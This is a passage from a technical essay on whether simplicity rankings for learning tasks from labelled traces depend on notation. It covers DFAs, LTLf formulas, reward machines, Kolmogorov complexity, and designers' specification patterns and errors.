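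For the button tasks, with base-2 logarithms, the formula gives 15 bits for D and 19.7 for A, "exactly one press". If each extra bit halves a task's prior probability, D starts out about 26 times as probable as A. That ratio comes from the extra bits needed to name a third state, and nothing about lamps or call buttons justifies it.

The code also differs sharply from a count of states. Take three propositions, and so eight letters, and compare two tasks:

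- "p is true on the last step" has two states and eight transitions that change state, and takes 53 bits.
- "Only q is true at some step, and all three are true at a later one" has three states and two such transitions, and takes about 28 bits.

Both tasks fit a sample with the success [{q}, {p,q,r}] and the failure [∅]. Of the two, a learner that minimises states would choose "p is true on the last step", and one that minimises bits would choose the other. Loops take no bits, so the code gives shorter descriptions to tasks that wait for one particular letter and ignore everything else. A code with one guard per transition would describe the first task in very few bits, since its guards are just p and ¬p.

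Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add two more biases before the search begins. They remove blank tiles from the labelled examples and merge repeated colours into one, which favours DFAs that do not count. They report that one of their baselines needed both steps. If a step without a press counts as blank, this preprocessing turns [p], [∅ p], [p ∅] and [p p] all into [p]. The first three are successes and the last is a failure, so no task in any notation can fit the processed examples.

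Prob-IRM shortens its traces in the same way. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the removal of repeats optional and explain that it assumes seeing the same letter again carries no information. Where that is false, their method may miss the best machine. Merging repeats is usually harmless when a robot is crossing a room, since it rarely matters whether it spent four steps in the hallway or seven. But if a button toggles a lamp, the task depends on the number of presses, and merging repeats removes that information before any measure of size is applied.

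### One DFA or three

The DISS experiments use an 8 by 8 grid, where wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32. The agent must reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava. If it touches blue water, it must visit a brown drying tile before recharging. In one demonstration, the agent goes straight to the recharging tile. In another, it slips into the water, visits a drying tile and then moves towards the recharging tile.

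Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested two versions of the problem. In one, DISS received two complete demonstrations and had to learn the whole task. In the other, it started with the parts of the task about lava and recharging, and received only the unfinished path through the water. They compared DISS with a search through DFAs in order of size, and with a version of DISS that chose at random where a relabelled path should leave the demonstration.

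DISS found low-energy DFAs in far fewer iterations than either the search by size or the random version. When it already knew part of the task, it needed fewer than six iterations. The running times differed less, with DISS taking 542 seconds to learn the whole task, the search by size 617 and the random version 764.

Energy is a poor test of the ranking because it includes size. A low energy shows that the search worked, but not that small DFAs tend to be the intended ones. The learned DFAs are more informative. In both versions they contained the rule about drying off, but they differed from the intended task on some traces that continue after the agent has visited a particular colour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of this to the grid and the planning horizon of 15 steps, which made many rival DFAs indistinguishable, some with exactly the same energy.

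Lauffer and colleagues repeated this example with one change of representation. Their learner returns several DFAs, and a trace succeeds only if all of them accept it. Every DFA must accept each positive example, but only one has to reject each negative example, which can save many states. In their illustration, an agent carries out two "first this, then that" tasks in parallel. A single DFA for both tasks needs nine states, while separate DFAs need three each.

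With several DFAs, even the number of states no longer gives a complete order. For example, a pair with three states each is neither larger nor smaller than a pair with two and four. The algorithm therefore returns one solution for each Pareto-optimal combination of sizes. Choosing among these solutions requires another criterion, and DISS uses the bit code.

The new version recovered the intended task exactly, whereas the single DFA from the original work had accepted traces that visit two colours in an order the task forbids. Both versions took about the same time and needed a similar number of labelled examples, fewer than 60 for the new one.

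The formula for the code suggests why. Suppose the intended task forbids two things throughout the episode, lava and recharging while wet. A more permissive rival task applies the same rules only until the agent first recharges. With four colours as letters, the sizes are as follows.

| Task | As one DFA | As a conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Rules apply throughout | 5 states, 92 bits | 3 DFAs, 46 bits |
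| Rules stop after the first recharge | 4 states, 51 bits | 2 DFAs, 55 bits |

The conjunction for the intended task has three DFAs, for lava, recharging and drying off, and the one for the rival has two, for lava and water. The rival is 41 bits shorter when each task is written as a single DFA, but the intended task is 9 bits shorter when they are written as these conjunctions. If the demonstrations hardly distinguish the two tasks, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found for many of their rivals, the choice between them depends on the representation.

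Lauffer and colleagues therefore give direct evidence, from one task on one grid, that representation can determine whether a learner recovers the task. The environment and outer algorithm stayed the same, but the inner search and size formula both changed. The two versions also did not learn from identical labels, because DISS generates its own labelled examples. The intended task is a list of conditions that must all hold, which is the kind of task a conjunction suits best.

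### Moving memory from one machine to another

Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, instead use separate automata for rewards and observations. In their example, an agent must fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine has two states, before and after the toilet, because the reward depends on nothing else. It does not record whether the agent has the key, which the agent needs to know to plan its route. Wu and colleagues keep the reward machine small and add a transition machine, a second automaton that predicts the next observation.

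Their method first infers the transition machine and attaches its current state to every observation, then infers the reward machine from these enriched traces. Both steps start from a tree of all the traces and greedily merge states as long as no recorded outputs conflict. This provably finds the smallest machine if the sample covers enough of the environment.

One experiment compared the method with and without trace enrichment on a randomly generated 25-by-25 grid.

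| Traces | Transition machine | Reward machine, enriched traces | Reward machine, plain traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 states | 2 states, 412 seconds | 218 states, 26,977 seconds |
| 10,000 | 7 states | 2 states, 4,175 seconds | 15 states, 4,253 seconds |

This comparison is cleaner than the one between one DFA and several, because both conditions used the same environment, amount of data and merging procedure. Still, the reduction from 15 states to two overstates the difference. The two-state reward machine works only together with the seven-state transition machine, which now holds most of the memory, and the pair can be in up to 14 combined states.

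The figure of 218 states also reflects the search more than the notation. Combining the transition machine and the small reward machine gives a single reward machine with at most 14 states that predicts the rewards in the same 1,000 plain traces. The greedy procedure missed this machine and returned one that is more than 15 times as large. Even the 15-state machine found from 10,000 traces is not minimal, since the combined machine is smaller. A study that compares notations by the size of what a heuristic returns can therefore mistake a weakness of the heuristic for a property of the notation.

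Wu and colleagues trained an agent with the two-state reward machine and the transition machine, and it converged to an optimal policy. They do not report doing the same with the machines that have 15 and 218 states, and they did not test whether the machines in this comparison match the ones that generated the grid.

The full method was also faster than two earlier ones on smaller grids. On the 3 by 3 grid it took 1.3 seconds, against 5.3 seconds for a method based on integer programming and 104 seconds for one based on hidden Markov models. On the 5 by 5 grid it found the correct automaton in 56 seconds, while both earlier methods ran out of time. The full method differs from the earlier ones in both representation and search algorithm, so the speedup cannot be attributed to either alone.

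### A learned machine that beats the correct one

Most of these studies judge a learned machine by how much reward an agent collects with it. The experiments with Prob-IRM give a reason to doubt that reward measures whether the learner has recovered the task.

In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events in a task were noisy. Agents with Prob-IRM collected about as much reward as agents with a correct, handmade machine on most tasks. ISA, which must fit every trace, did well without noise and much worse with it. On the task of visiting four places in order, it failed to converge once there was noise. Both methods write guards as combinations of literals, so the experiments largely compare two objectives within one notation, although the data also differ because each agent gathers its own traces. Search also affects the results. ISA failed on one task even without noise,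 and the authors think it received too many conflicting traces at once and ran out of time.

In a further test on the coffee task, with noise on the sensors for coffee, office and decorations, the learned machine led to more reward than the handmade one. The agent cannot be sure which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each state. In the correct machine, seeing coffee and office together leads straight to success. Because both sensors are unreliable, every step adds a little probability to the accepting state, so the episode may eventually end although the agent has delivered nothing. The learned machine built up this probability more slowly, which made training easier.

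An inferred automaton can be a better training aid than the correct one because it differs from the intended task. Reward therefore doesn't measure whether a learner has recovered that task, and high reward in the experiments with JIRP or with the cookie machines is weak evidence that those learners did.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gives the same labelled traces to learners in all three notations and checks which learners return the intended task. Such an experiment looks feasible for small tasks, but it would have to avoid the problems described above.

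Such an experiment would start from tasks that people have described in ordinary language, before anyone writes them as automata or formulas. Otherwise the choice of tasks could determine the result. For example, a task given as a list of conditions favours a conjunction of DFAs. The designers would then label a common set of traces, and nobody would remove blank steps or merge repeated letters.

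Using a common pool of candidates, instead of a different search for each notation, would avoid the confusion between ranking and search. With one proposition, there are 5,832 ways to fill in a DFA with three states (729 tables, each with eight choices of accepting states), and a computer can check all of them against a sample in moments. Formulas up to a certain size can be added after converting them to their smallest DFAs, which also reveals duplicates. Each measure then ranks the same set of tasks that fit the sample. If several tie for first place, the experiment should report all of them, since a solver's arbitrary choice among them could look like a success.

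The main result would be how often each measure ranks the intended task first. Comparing smallest DFAs can decide exactly whether the top-ranked task is the intended one. A second result would be the share of new traces that the top-ranked task misclassifies, because some wrong tasks do much more harm than others. For tasks that all three notations can express, repeating the ranking as the sample grows would show how many extra labels a poor choice of notation requires.

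## Is there a measure of simplicity that does not depend on notation?

An experiment of this kind would compare measures that people already use. A more ambitious goal is to find one measure that is correct whatever the notation. Code length alone cannot be that measure, because for any ranking of finitely many tasks, some code gives shorter descriptions to the tasks ranked higher.

To prove this, let T₁, …, T_K be the candidates in the preferred order, and take any prefix-free code for all tasks, meaning one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The new code gives Tᵢ a codeword of i − 1 ones followed by a zero, so T₁ gets 0, T₂ gets 10 and T₃ gets 110. Every other task gets K ones followed by its old codeword. The new code is also prefix-free, because each candidate's codeword has its only zero at a different place among the first K, while all other codewords begin with K ones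 and then differ as they did before. Tᵢ now takes i bits, and every task off the list takes K bits more than before.

The four button tasks can be ordered in 24 ways, and each order has such a code. For example, assigning the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 1110 to B, D, A and C makes B the simplest of the four and C the most complex, and lengthens every other task's codeword by four bits. The counting argument behind the theorem of Blumer and colleagues applies equally to all 24 codes.

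The lengths of these codes leave out the lookup table that describes the four tasks, which a reader must already have to understand the codes. Counting the table would not remove the dependence on notation, because the table must also be written in some language, and its length depends on which language is chosen. Anyone who objects that leaving out the table is cheating therefore needs a standard of simplicity that does not come from a choice of notation.

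### Counting the states of the smallest automaton

The number of states in a task's smallest DFA is an obvious candidate. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, it depends only on the set of accepted traces, so it requires no choice of operators, guards or a rule for repeated parts. Relabelling the letters in the same one-to-one way at every step also leaves the count unchanged. For example, replacing the first switch's sensor with one for the stairwell lamp reversed the order of two guards, but it does not change any state count.

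The number of states does depend on the direction of reading. The task "p at step k from the start" needs k + 2 states, with one for each number of steps read from 0 to k − 1, one for success and one for failure. The reversed task, "p held k steps from the end", needs 2^k. An automaton that reads traces backwards needs 2^k states for the first task and k + 2 for the second, so changing the direction can change which of two tasks is simpler.

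| Task | States, reading forwards | States, reading backwards |
|---|---|---|
| p at the tenth step | 12 | 1,024 |
| p held four steps from the end | 16 | 6 |

A reward machine that runs alongside an agent has good reason to read forwards, because the agent receives its letters in that order. This reason doesn't apply to a designer who labels finished episodes and can read them in either direction.

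The count also depends on the propositions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later.

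Let p mean "the valve is open", and let g agree with p before step t and with ¬p from step t onwards. In terms of p, an automaton for the task "always p" needs two states, one for traces that are still successful and one for failure. In terms of g, the same task requires g at the first t − 1 steps and ¬g at every later one, so the automaton must count the steps. It needs t − 1 states for the steps before t, one for all later steps and one for failure, for a total of t + 1. With t = 10, that is 11 states instead of two. The task "always g" needs two states in terms of g and 11 in terms of p.

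Suppose a designer supplies the success [p p p] and the failure [∅]. All these steps come before the tenth, so a sensor for g would have recorded the same pattern. If the candidates are "always p" and "always g", a learner that minimises states returns "always p" when the sensor records p and "always g" when it records g. The two tasks have opposite requirements from the tenth step on.

The definition of g mentions a particular step, but so does the definition of p if we start from g: p is "g before step t and not g afterwards". The mention of a step is therefore not a reason to dismiss g, and Goodman made the same reply about green and grue. A property like g can also be quite ordinary. If a timetable keeps the valve open for nine steps and shut from then on, g means "the valve is as the timetable requires", which a maintenance log might well record.

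An even more ordinary change of sensor can reverse an order. In the toggled lamp example, the sensor could record l, meaning "the lamp is lit after this step", instead of the presses.

| Task | States, recording presses | States, recording the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of presses | 2 | 2 |
| The last step is a press | 2 | 4 |
| Exactly one press | 3 | 3 |

When the sensor reports the lamp's state instead of presses, "the last step is a press" becomes "the lamp has just changed", so the automaton must remember both the lamp's state and the current verdict. This task is simpler than "exactly one press" with the press sensor but more complex with the lamp sensor. Changing the sensor affects formulas even more. "An odd number of presses", which had no LTLf formula, becomes G F l, with three nodes.

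If a machine with m states can translate the new records into the old ones step by step, switching to the new records multiplies the state count by at most m, because running this machine alongside the original DFA gives an automaton for the new records. The factor is 2 for the lamp and t for the valve. State counts are therefore fairly stable when translating between the competing sensors' records takes little memory. This is a real advantage among the measures in use, but it does not make a two-state automaton simpler than a three-state one.

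### The length of the shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures a task by the length of the shortest program that reads any trace and decides whether the trace belongs to the task. This answers the complaint about lookup tables, because the length includes any table the program uses. The program runs on a universal machine U, which can imitate any other computer when given a suitable description of it. K_U(T) denotes the length in bits of the shortest program for task T.

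The invariance theorem limits the effect of choosing U. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every task T,

|K_U(T) − K_V(T)| ≤ c.

The proof puts a fixed string that makes U simulate V in front of the shortest program for T on V. This gives a program for T on U, so K_U(T) is at most K_V(T) plus the length of that string. The same argument works with the machines exchanged. The constant c is the length of the longer of the two strings, so it depends on the machines but not on T.

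The theorem does not cover DFAs or LTLf formulas because neither is a universal language. No fixed prefix turns an LTLf formula into an interpreter for automaton tables. The task "p held k steps from the end" needs a formula of k + 5 nodes but an automaton of 2^k states, so no constant bounds the difference. A program for this task contains only a fixed text and the number k, which takes about 20 bits when k is a million. A program can also be a fixed interpreter followed by a formula or a table, so the shortest program is never longer than the shorter of the two by more than a constant.

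But this constant can be large compared with the differences in length that determine which task is simpler. In the code that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use, "an odd number of presses" and "exactly one press" differ by 4.7 bits. A translator of 100 characters, at eight bits each, takes 800 bits, so the theorem allows the length of a task's shortest description to differ by that much between two machines.

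*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example. If a string s records a million coin tosses, then on an ordinary universal machine it almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits. A second machine prints s when its input is the single bit 0, and when its input begins with 1, it runs the rest as a program for the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal. It makes every other string one bit more complex, and reduces the complexity of s from about a million bits to one. This is the construction from the start of the section with K = 1.

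Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff Induction* that how much the choice of machine matters depends on what we fix first. If we fix two machines and then study longer and longer sequences, the complexity per symbol becomes the same on both. But if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference in complexity as large as we like. A learner with a handful of labelled traces and a few rival tasks is in the second situation.

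Defenders of the theory answer that data and background knowledge can reduce the problem. They are mainly interested in Solomonoff induction, a 1964 method that predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging over all programs, weighting each n-bit program by 2^(−n). Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), hold that the choice of machine affects only short sequences, and they suggest lengthening the sequence by putting all relevant knowledge before the data. This is sound advice if the machine is already fixed, but someone who chooses the machine afterwards can still obtain any prediction from any finite sequence. For task learning, the relevant knowledge would also include what designers tend to want, so that knowledge would largely determine which task is learned, as simplicity was supposed to do.

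Müller tried to single out natural machines mathematically, on the idea that unnatural ones should be hard to imitate. The rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. He therefore considered a random walk that feeds each machine random bits and moves to whichever machine it then imitates. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, natural machines would have high ones, and averaging over all machines would remove the arbitrary choice of machine.

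The walk does not settle into stable frequencies. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which i random bits lead from M_i to M_(i+1) with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of following the series forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies. But applying any computable one-to-one renaming to all outputs of such a set gives another set with equally stable frequencies, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original. Müller compares this to encoding the positions and velocities of gas particles in different data formats, and concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. The failure is proven only for the random walk, and the claim about all other attempts rests on an analogy, though a persuasive one, since renaming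 is also how g replaced p in the valve example.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that have a short translator to and from some reference machine. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), observes that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

For prediction, the choice of machine at least has a bounded effect. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence, its number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine changes this bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no similar guarantee exists for an agent that acts. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that weights all computable environments in a similar way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct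 weights under which the agent believes that its first departure from the policy will bring zero reward for ever. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so, and therefore never gets the evidence that would correct its belief. They also show that some universal machine makes every policy optimal for an agent with a finite lifetime, although they concede that this machine is unnatural.

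A milder version of the same problem could arise in learners such as JIRP, where the agent collects the traces used to infer the task. If a wrong task ranks highest, an agent trained on it may rarely produce the trace that would refute it. A learner with a fixed set of labelled traces avoids this difficulty but cannot obtain more evidence.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a practical learner would have to approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) identifies a conflict between this solution and the usual reply to worries about the choice of machine, which is that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run. Computable approximations lose that guarantee of convergence. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of machine and limits. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore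 does not rule out tree size, state count or the rigged code for the button tasks.

### Mixing notations

A more modest proposal is to use several notations at once. Suppose each notation i has a prefix-free code in which task T takes ℓᵢ(T) bits, with an infinite length if the notation cannot express T. Give the notations positive weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and define

M(T) = Σ wᵢ · 2^(−ℓᵢ(T)).

The mixture's length for T is −log₂ M(T). A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so M(T) ≥ wᵢ · 2^(−ℓᵢ(T)) for every i. Taking logarithms gives

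−log₂ M(T) ≤ ℓᵢ(T) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

With three equally weighted notations, the mixture's length exceeds the shortest of the three by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. It is never below the shortest, because M(T) is a weighted average and cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Sterkenburg gives the same derivation for predictors. A predictor's total loss on a sequence is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the observed outcomes. On any sequence, the mixture's loss exceeds that of any predictor i in the mixture by at most log₂(1/wᵢ).

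An equal mixture of the three notations removes the largest disagreements between them. In the plain codes used earlier, "p held ten steps from the end" takes 60 bits as a formula and 21,504 as a table, while "an odd number of presses" takes six bits as a table and has no formula. Ignoring the few bits needed to state the sizes, the mixture takes at most 61.6 bits for the first task and 7.6 for the second, so neither task is rated complex just because one notation describes it badly.

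The mixture can also settle a disagreement between notations. In the grid experiment of Lauffer and colleagues, the intended task took 92 bits as one DFA and 46 as a conjunction, while the more permissive rival took 51 and 55. If we treat these sizes as code lengths, an equal mixture gives about 47 bits for the intended task and 52 for the rival, making the intended task simpler by five bits. This order is fairly robust, since it reverses only if the weight on conjunctions falls below about 3 per cent.

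The mixture still depends on which notations it includes and how they are weighted. The bound compares the mixture only with the notations in it, and adding more of them loosens the bound. With a thousand equally weighted notations, a task can come out up to ten bits longer than in its shortest notation, which is more than the difference between many rival tasks. The weights matter most when two notations rank tasks in opposite orders by similar margins. Suppose one task takes 20 bits as a table and 30 as a formula, and another takes 30 as a table and 20 as a formula. The tasks tie under equal weights, and doubling one notation's weight relative to the other's makes the task that is shorter in that notation simpler by almost a bit.

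The derivation also doesn't exclude bad notations. If the rigged code from the start of the section joins the other three with equal weight, the task it was rigged to favour takes at most three bits, one for its codeword and two for the weight of a quarter. To keep that code out, someone has to decide which notations are reasonable. Solomonoff's method doesn't avoid this choice, because it is a mixture of the same kind. Sterkenburg reports a theorem that choosing a universal machine for the method amounts to choosing the weights.

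### Ordering tasks by the traces they accept

The last proposal compares the sets of traces directly, without using descriptions of the tasks. One task is more specific than another if the traces it accepts are a proper subset of those the other accepts. This order does not depend on a code, and it stays the same under the changes of sensor that altered the state counts. Replacing p with g, or presses with the lamp, turns each trace into exactly one other trace, so subsets remain subsets.

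Specificity is only a partial order. Among the button tasks, A ("exactly one press") is contained in both C and D, and B is contained in C, but neither A nor B contains the other. Preferring the most specific task also selects the wrong task, since the most specific task that fits any sample is just the list of its positive traces.

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, therefore combine specificity with a limit on size. They work without negative examples, which can be unrealistic to collect when a failure means a car hits a pedestrian. Neider and Roy describe learning from positive examples alone as inherently ill-posed. Given a set of positive traces and a bound n, the learner must return a DFA with at most n states that accepts all of them, such that no other such DFA accepts a proper subset of its traces. Avellaneda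 and Petrenko proposed this formulation for DFAs in 2018. Roy and colleagues extend it to LTLf, where n limits the number of distinct subformulas.

The button traces show what the bound does. Keep only the three successes, [p], [∅ p] and [p ∅]. For DFAs, the result changes with n as follows:

- With one state, the only DFA that fits accepts every trace.
- With two states, the DFAs that fit describe "an odd number of presses", "at least one press", "at least one step" and "every trace". Each lies inside the next, so the answer is "an odd number of presses".
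- With three states, "exactly one press" is an answer, because no other three-state DFA that fits accepts a proper subset of its traces.
- With five states, the answer is the list of the three examples.

For formulas with at most two distinct subformulas, the answer is F p, "at least one press". The same traces, the same order and the same bound of two therefore give different tasks for DFAs and for formulas. Choosing among the tasks within the bound by inclusion does not depend on notation, but which tasks are within the bound does.

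The algorithm for DFAs starts from the automaton that accepts everything. It uses a logic solver to find a DFA within the bound that accepts all the examples and strictly fewer traces than the current one, and repeats this until none exists. To test strictness, the solver looks for a trace that the old automaton accepts and the new one rejects. If such a trace exists, there is one of at most n² steps. For LTLf, the limit is 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, because a formula's DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Roy and colleagues used a limit of eight steps in their experiments, so their results are not guaranteed to be most specific.

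They tested the DFA algorithm on 28 random automata with two to ten states, each with 1,000 positive traces. It needed about 14 per cent as many iterations as Avellaneda and Petrenko's method, which generates negative examples one at a time, but took 9 per cent longer on average. For LTLf they used 12 common patterns with 10,000 traces each. A partly symbolic method was nearly three times as fast as one that relies on generated negative examples. Its formula was at least as specific as the formula used to generate the traces for five of the 12 patterns, compared with three for the other method. The learners also found readable rules in simulated flights of an unmanned aircraft, such as that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll.

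These experiments mainly measure speed. A formula at least as specific as the original may still be the wrong one, since the list of examples would pass the same test. But the low figures of five and three suggest that the limit of ten subformulas, the shortened horizon or the time limit often kept the learner from finding a formula as specific as the original.

Counting the traces each task accepts replaces the partial order with one that can compare any two tasks. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) uses such counts for DFAs but keeps the limit of n states. A related measure is density, the share of all traces of a given length that a task accepts. Among the button tasks, A accepts the fewest ten-step traces and C the most, while B and D tie, so A is the most specific by this measure.

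Density depends on the chosen length. "The episode has an even number of steps" has density 1 at even lengths and 0 at odd ones, so its density has no limit as length grows. *The Density of Linear-time Properties* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2018) studies infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, and notes that on finite traces, by contrast, regular properties may have no limiting density. For temporal formulas on infinite traces the limit does exist, but it separates few tasks. *Learning Temporal Properties from Few, Positive Examples* (Göbl, 2023) gives it as 0 for invariants such as "always p" and 1 for guarantees such as "eventually p". Since "always p" and "always p or q" both have density 0, this measure cannot rank one as simpler than the other.

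A change of vocabulary can reverse a density order too. Density treats all letters as equally common. Suppose p means "the door is unlocked", which is true exactly when both of its bolts are drawn, and compare two tasks on traces of at least two steps:

| Task | Density with a sensor for p | Density with a sensor for each bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Not p on the last step | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| p on at least one of the last two steps | 3/4 | 7/16 |

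Density also favours memorising the examples, so it needs either a bound on size or a penalty for it. Göbl's bachelor's thesis at Saarland University uses a penalty, following the minimum description length principle, which adds the length of a hypothesis to the length of the data encoded using that hypothesis. If a task accepts m traces of a given length and all are equally likely, identifying one of them takes log₂ m bits.

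The effect can be strong enough for a single example to reverse the order of two tasks. In the code of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, "an odd number of presses" had a lead of 4.7 bits over "exactly one press". But identifying a particular ten-step success with one press takes 9 bits under "an odd number of presses" and only 3.3 under "exactly one press", which puts "exactly one press" ahead by one bit. This calculation assumes that the designer picked the example at random from all successful traces, but somebody who wants the lamp on will usually press the button once, even though any odd number would work.

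Göbl's rankings multiply a score for small size by a score for accepting few traces. In most of the experiments on finite traces, the learner received 50 traces of ten steps and chose among formulas taken from 5,000 random ones and their parts. One ranking initially counted a trace as a success if some continuation could satisfy the formula. It put most of the "always" properties in the benchmarks in first place, but found none of the properties that require something to happen eventually. Any finite trace can be continued so that "eventually a" comes true, so under this rule the formula accepts the same traces as "true".

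Göbl then counted a trace as a success only if every continuation satisfied the formula. The same ranking put a U b first but missed "eventually a" even with 1,000 traces. Another ranking, which halves the score for each additional node and measures specificity by density, found "eventually a" with 1,000 traces but left ¬(a U (b U c)) out of its top five, although the first ranking had placed it second. Göbl concludes that the right ranking depends on how restrictive the target is, which a learner would have to know before finding the task.

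## Does any simplicity ranking track what the designer meant?

No ranking of tasks is mathematically the correct one, but one could still be a better guide than the others to what designers mean. If designers mostly want tasks with short formulas, a learner that minimises formula size will often return the intended task. Whether they do is an empirical question.

### Code lengths as predictions

Suppose designers draw the tasks they want from a probability distribution P. Ignoring rounding to whole bits, the code with the smallest average length gives each task T

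−log₂ P(T)

bits. A task that half of all designers want gets one bit, and a task that one designer in 1,024 wants gets ten. Any code is therefore also a prediction about designers. If one task's code is 8 bits shorter than another's, the code predicts that designers want the first task 2^8 = 256 times as often.

A prefix-free code that uses ℓ(T) bits for task T wastes, on average,

Σ P(T) · (ℓ(T) + log₂ P(T))

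bits per task. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the lengths are ideal. Nobody knows P, but comparing two codes doesn't require knowing it. The part with log₂ P(T) is the same for both codes, so the difference in waste equals the difference in average length, which a sample of real tasks can estimate.

To test whether a notation tracks what designers meant, we can collect specifications they wrote for real projects and work out which set of traces each one describes. We then find the shortest description of each task in every notation. We use part of the collection to settle the details of each code, such as how many bits an operator takes, then encode the rest and compare the totals. Suppose there are 200 held-out specifications and one notation uses three fewer bits per task than another on average. Its total is 600 bits shorter, and it gives a typical intended task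 eight times the probability.

The held-out part is essential because a code can favour any list of tasks that its author knows in advance, as the proof about arbitrary orders showed. The formula code also needs a codeword that means "a table follows". Without one, a single task that LTLf cannot express would have infinite length and decide the comparison.

The test needs no example traces, so it is easier to run than an experiment with competing learners. But it measures only an average, so a notation could score best overall and still rank the wrong task first for many samples.

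### What designers write

One argument for favouring temporal logic is that designers already write in it, and their formulas fall into a few familiar patterns. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects, on subjects ranging from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. Of these, 511 (92 per cent) matched one of eight patterns. The most common was response ("whenever P happens, S follows"), with 245 cases, followed by universality ("P always holds") with 119 and absence ("P never happens") with 85.

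Each pattern can apply to a whole execution or to part of it, such as the stretch between two events. The table below lists the five most common patterns that apply to whole executions, with the sizes of their basic forms on finite traces.

| Pattern | Formula | Tree size | DFA states | Specifications found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | G(P → F S) | 5 | 2 | 241 |
| Universality | G P | 2 | 2 | 110 |
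| Absence | G ¬P | 3 | 2 | 41 |
| Precedence: S comes before any P | ¬(¬S U P) | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Existence | F P | 2 | 2 | 12 |

Tree size predicts these frequencies badly. At four bits per node, F P takes 8 bits and G(P → F S) takes 20, so the code predicts that designers want existence 4,096 times as often as response. In the survey, response is 20 times as common. With two propositions, each pattern gives two tasks, so the number of ways to fill in the patterns does not explain the mismatch.

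Counting states does better on this pair, since both tasks need two states. Four of the five patterns have two-state automata, and these four cover 404 of the 555 specifications, although some variants of response need a third state. But with two propositions there are 480 different two-state tasks, including "p holds at an odd number of steps", and counting states ranks them all equally. A code that lists the patterns by frequency would beat both measures on this collection, but its advantage would come from information about designers, not from brevity in either notation.

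The survey is also an imperfect sample of what designers want. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, and the other contributors were largely people who built or used verification tools. The sample also includes only requirements that the notations could express. For example, LTL cannot express "an odd number of presses", so a collection of LTL formulas cannot include that requirement, however many designers want it.

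Before Dwyer and colleagues developed their pattern system, 5 per cent of the specifications that they and their associates wrote applied to only part of an execution. Afterwards, 33 per cent did. A code fitted to the earlier specifications would use an average of about 1.5 bits per later specification to record whether that specification covers the whole execution, while a code that treated the two options as equally likely would use one bit. So the distribution P may depend on the notation and tools that designers have, and when one group's habits change, a ranking fitted to the old habits can do worse than treating all options as equally likely.

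The collection is still a plausible place to start the code-length test. The Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications* describes each specification, often with the requirement in prose next to the formula.

### From the formula to the intention

Even a perfect record of what designers wrote would not always show what they meant. Dwyer and colleagues found that about ten of the specifications they studied were clearly wrong, because the formula either did not match the prose or made no sense. They counted each of these under the pattern its author seemed to have intended.

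Controlled studies find much higher error rates. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between English and LTL. When writing formulas, students were wrong 47 per cent of the time in each of two rounds, and researchers were wrong 28 per cent of the time. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, where students got 23 and 24 per cent wrong in the two rounds and researchers got 15 per cent wrong.

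Many of the errors make formulas shorter. The most common one in writing was to leave out a G. In another example, the correct formula for "x happens exactly once" was

F x ∧ G(x → X G ¬x),

which has 10 nodes, but the respondent wrote F(x ∧ X G ¬x), which has 7. On infinite traces, the shorter formula accepts any trace in which x happens at least once and eventually stops for good. A robot that calls the nurse three times would satisfy it. Some errors add operators instead, but omissions were more common. If working specifications contain similar mistakes, a code-length test on the formulas as written would make short formulas look closer to people's intentions than they are.

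*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to LTLf. Students who had been taught the logic got 21 to 25 per cent of their formulas wrong, and attendees of a research symposium on LTLf got 34 per cent wrong. The symposium group made only 8 per cent errors when deciding whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Designers who label episodes don't have to interpret a formula, so their labels are probably a more reliable record of what they want than formulas they write.

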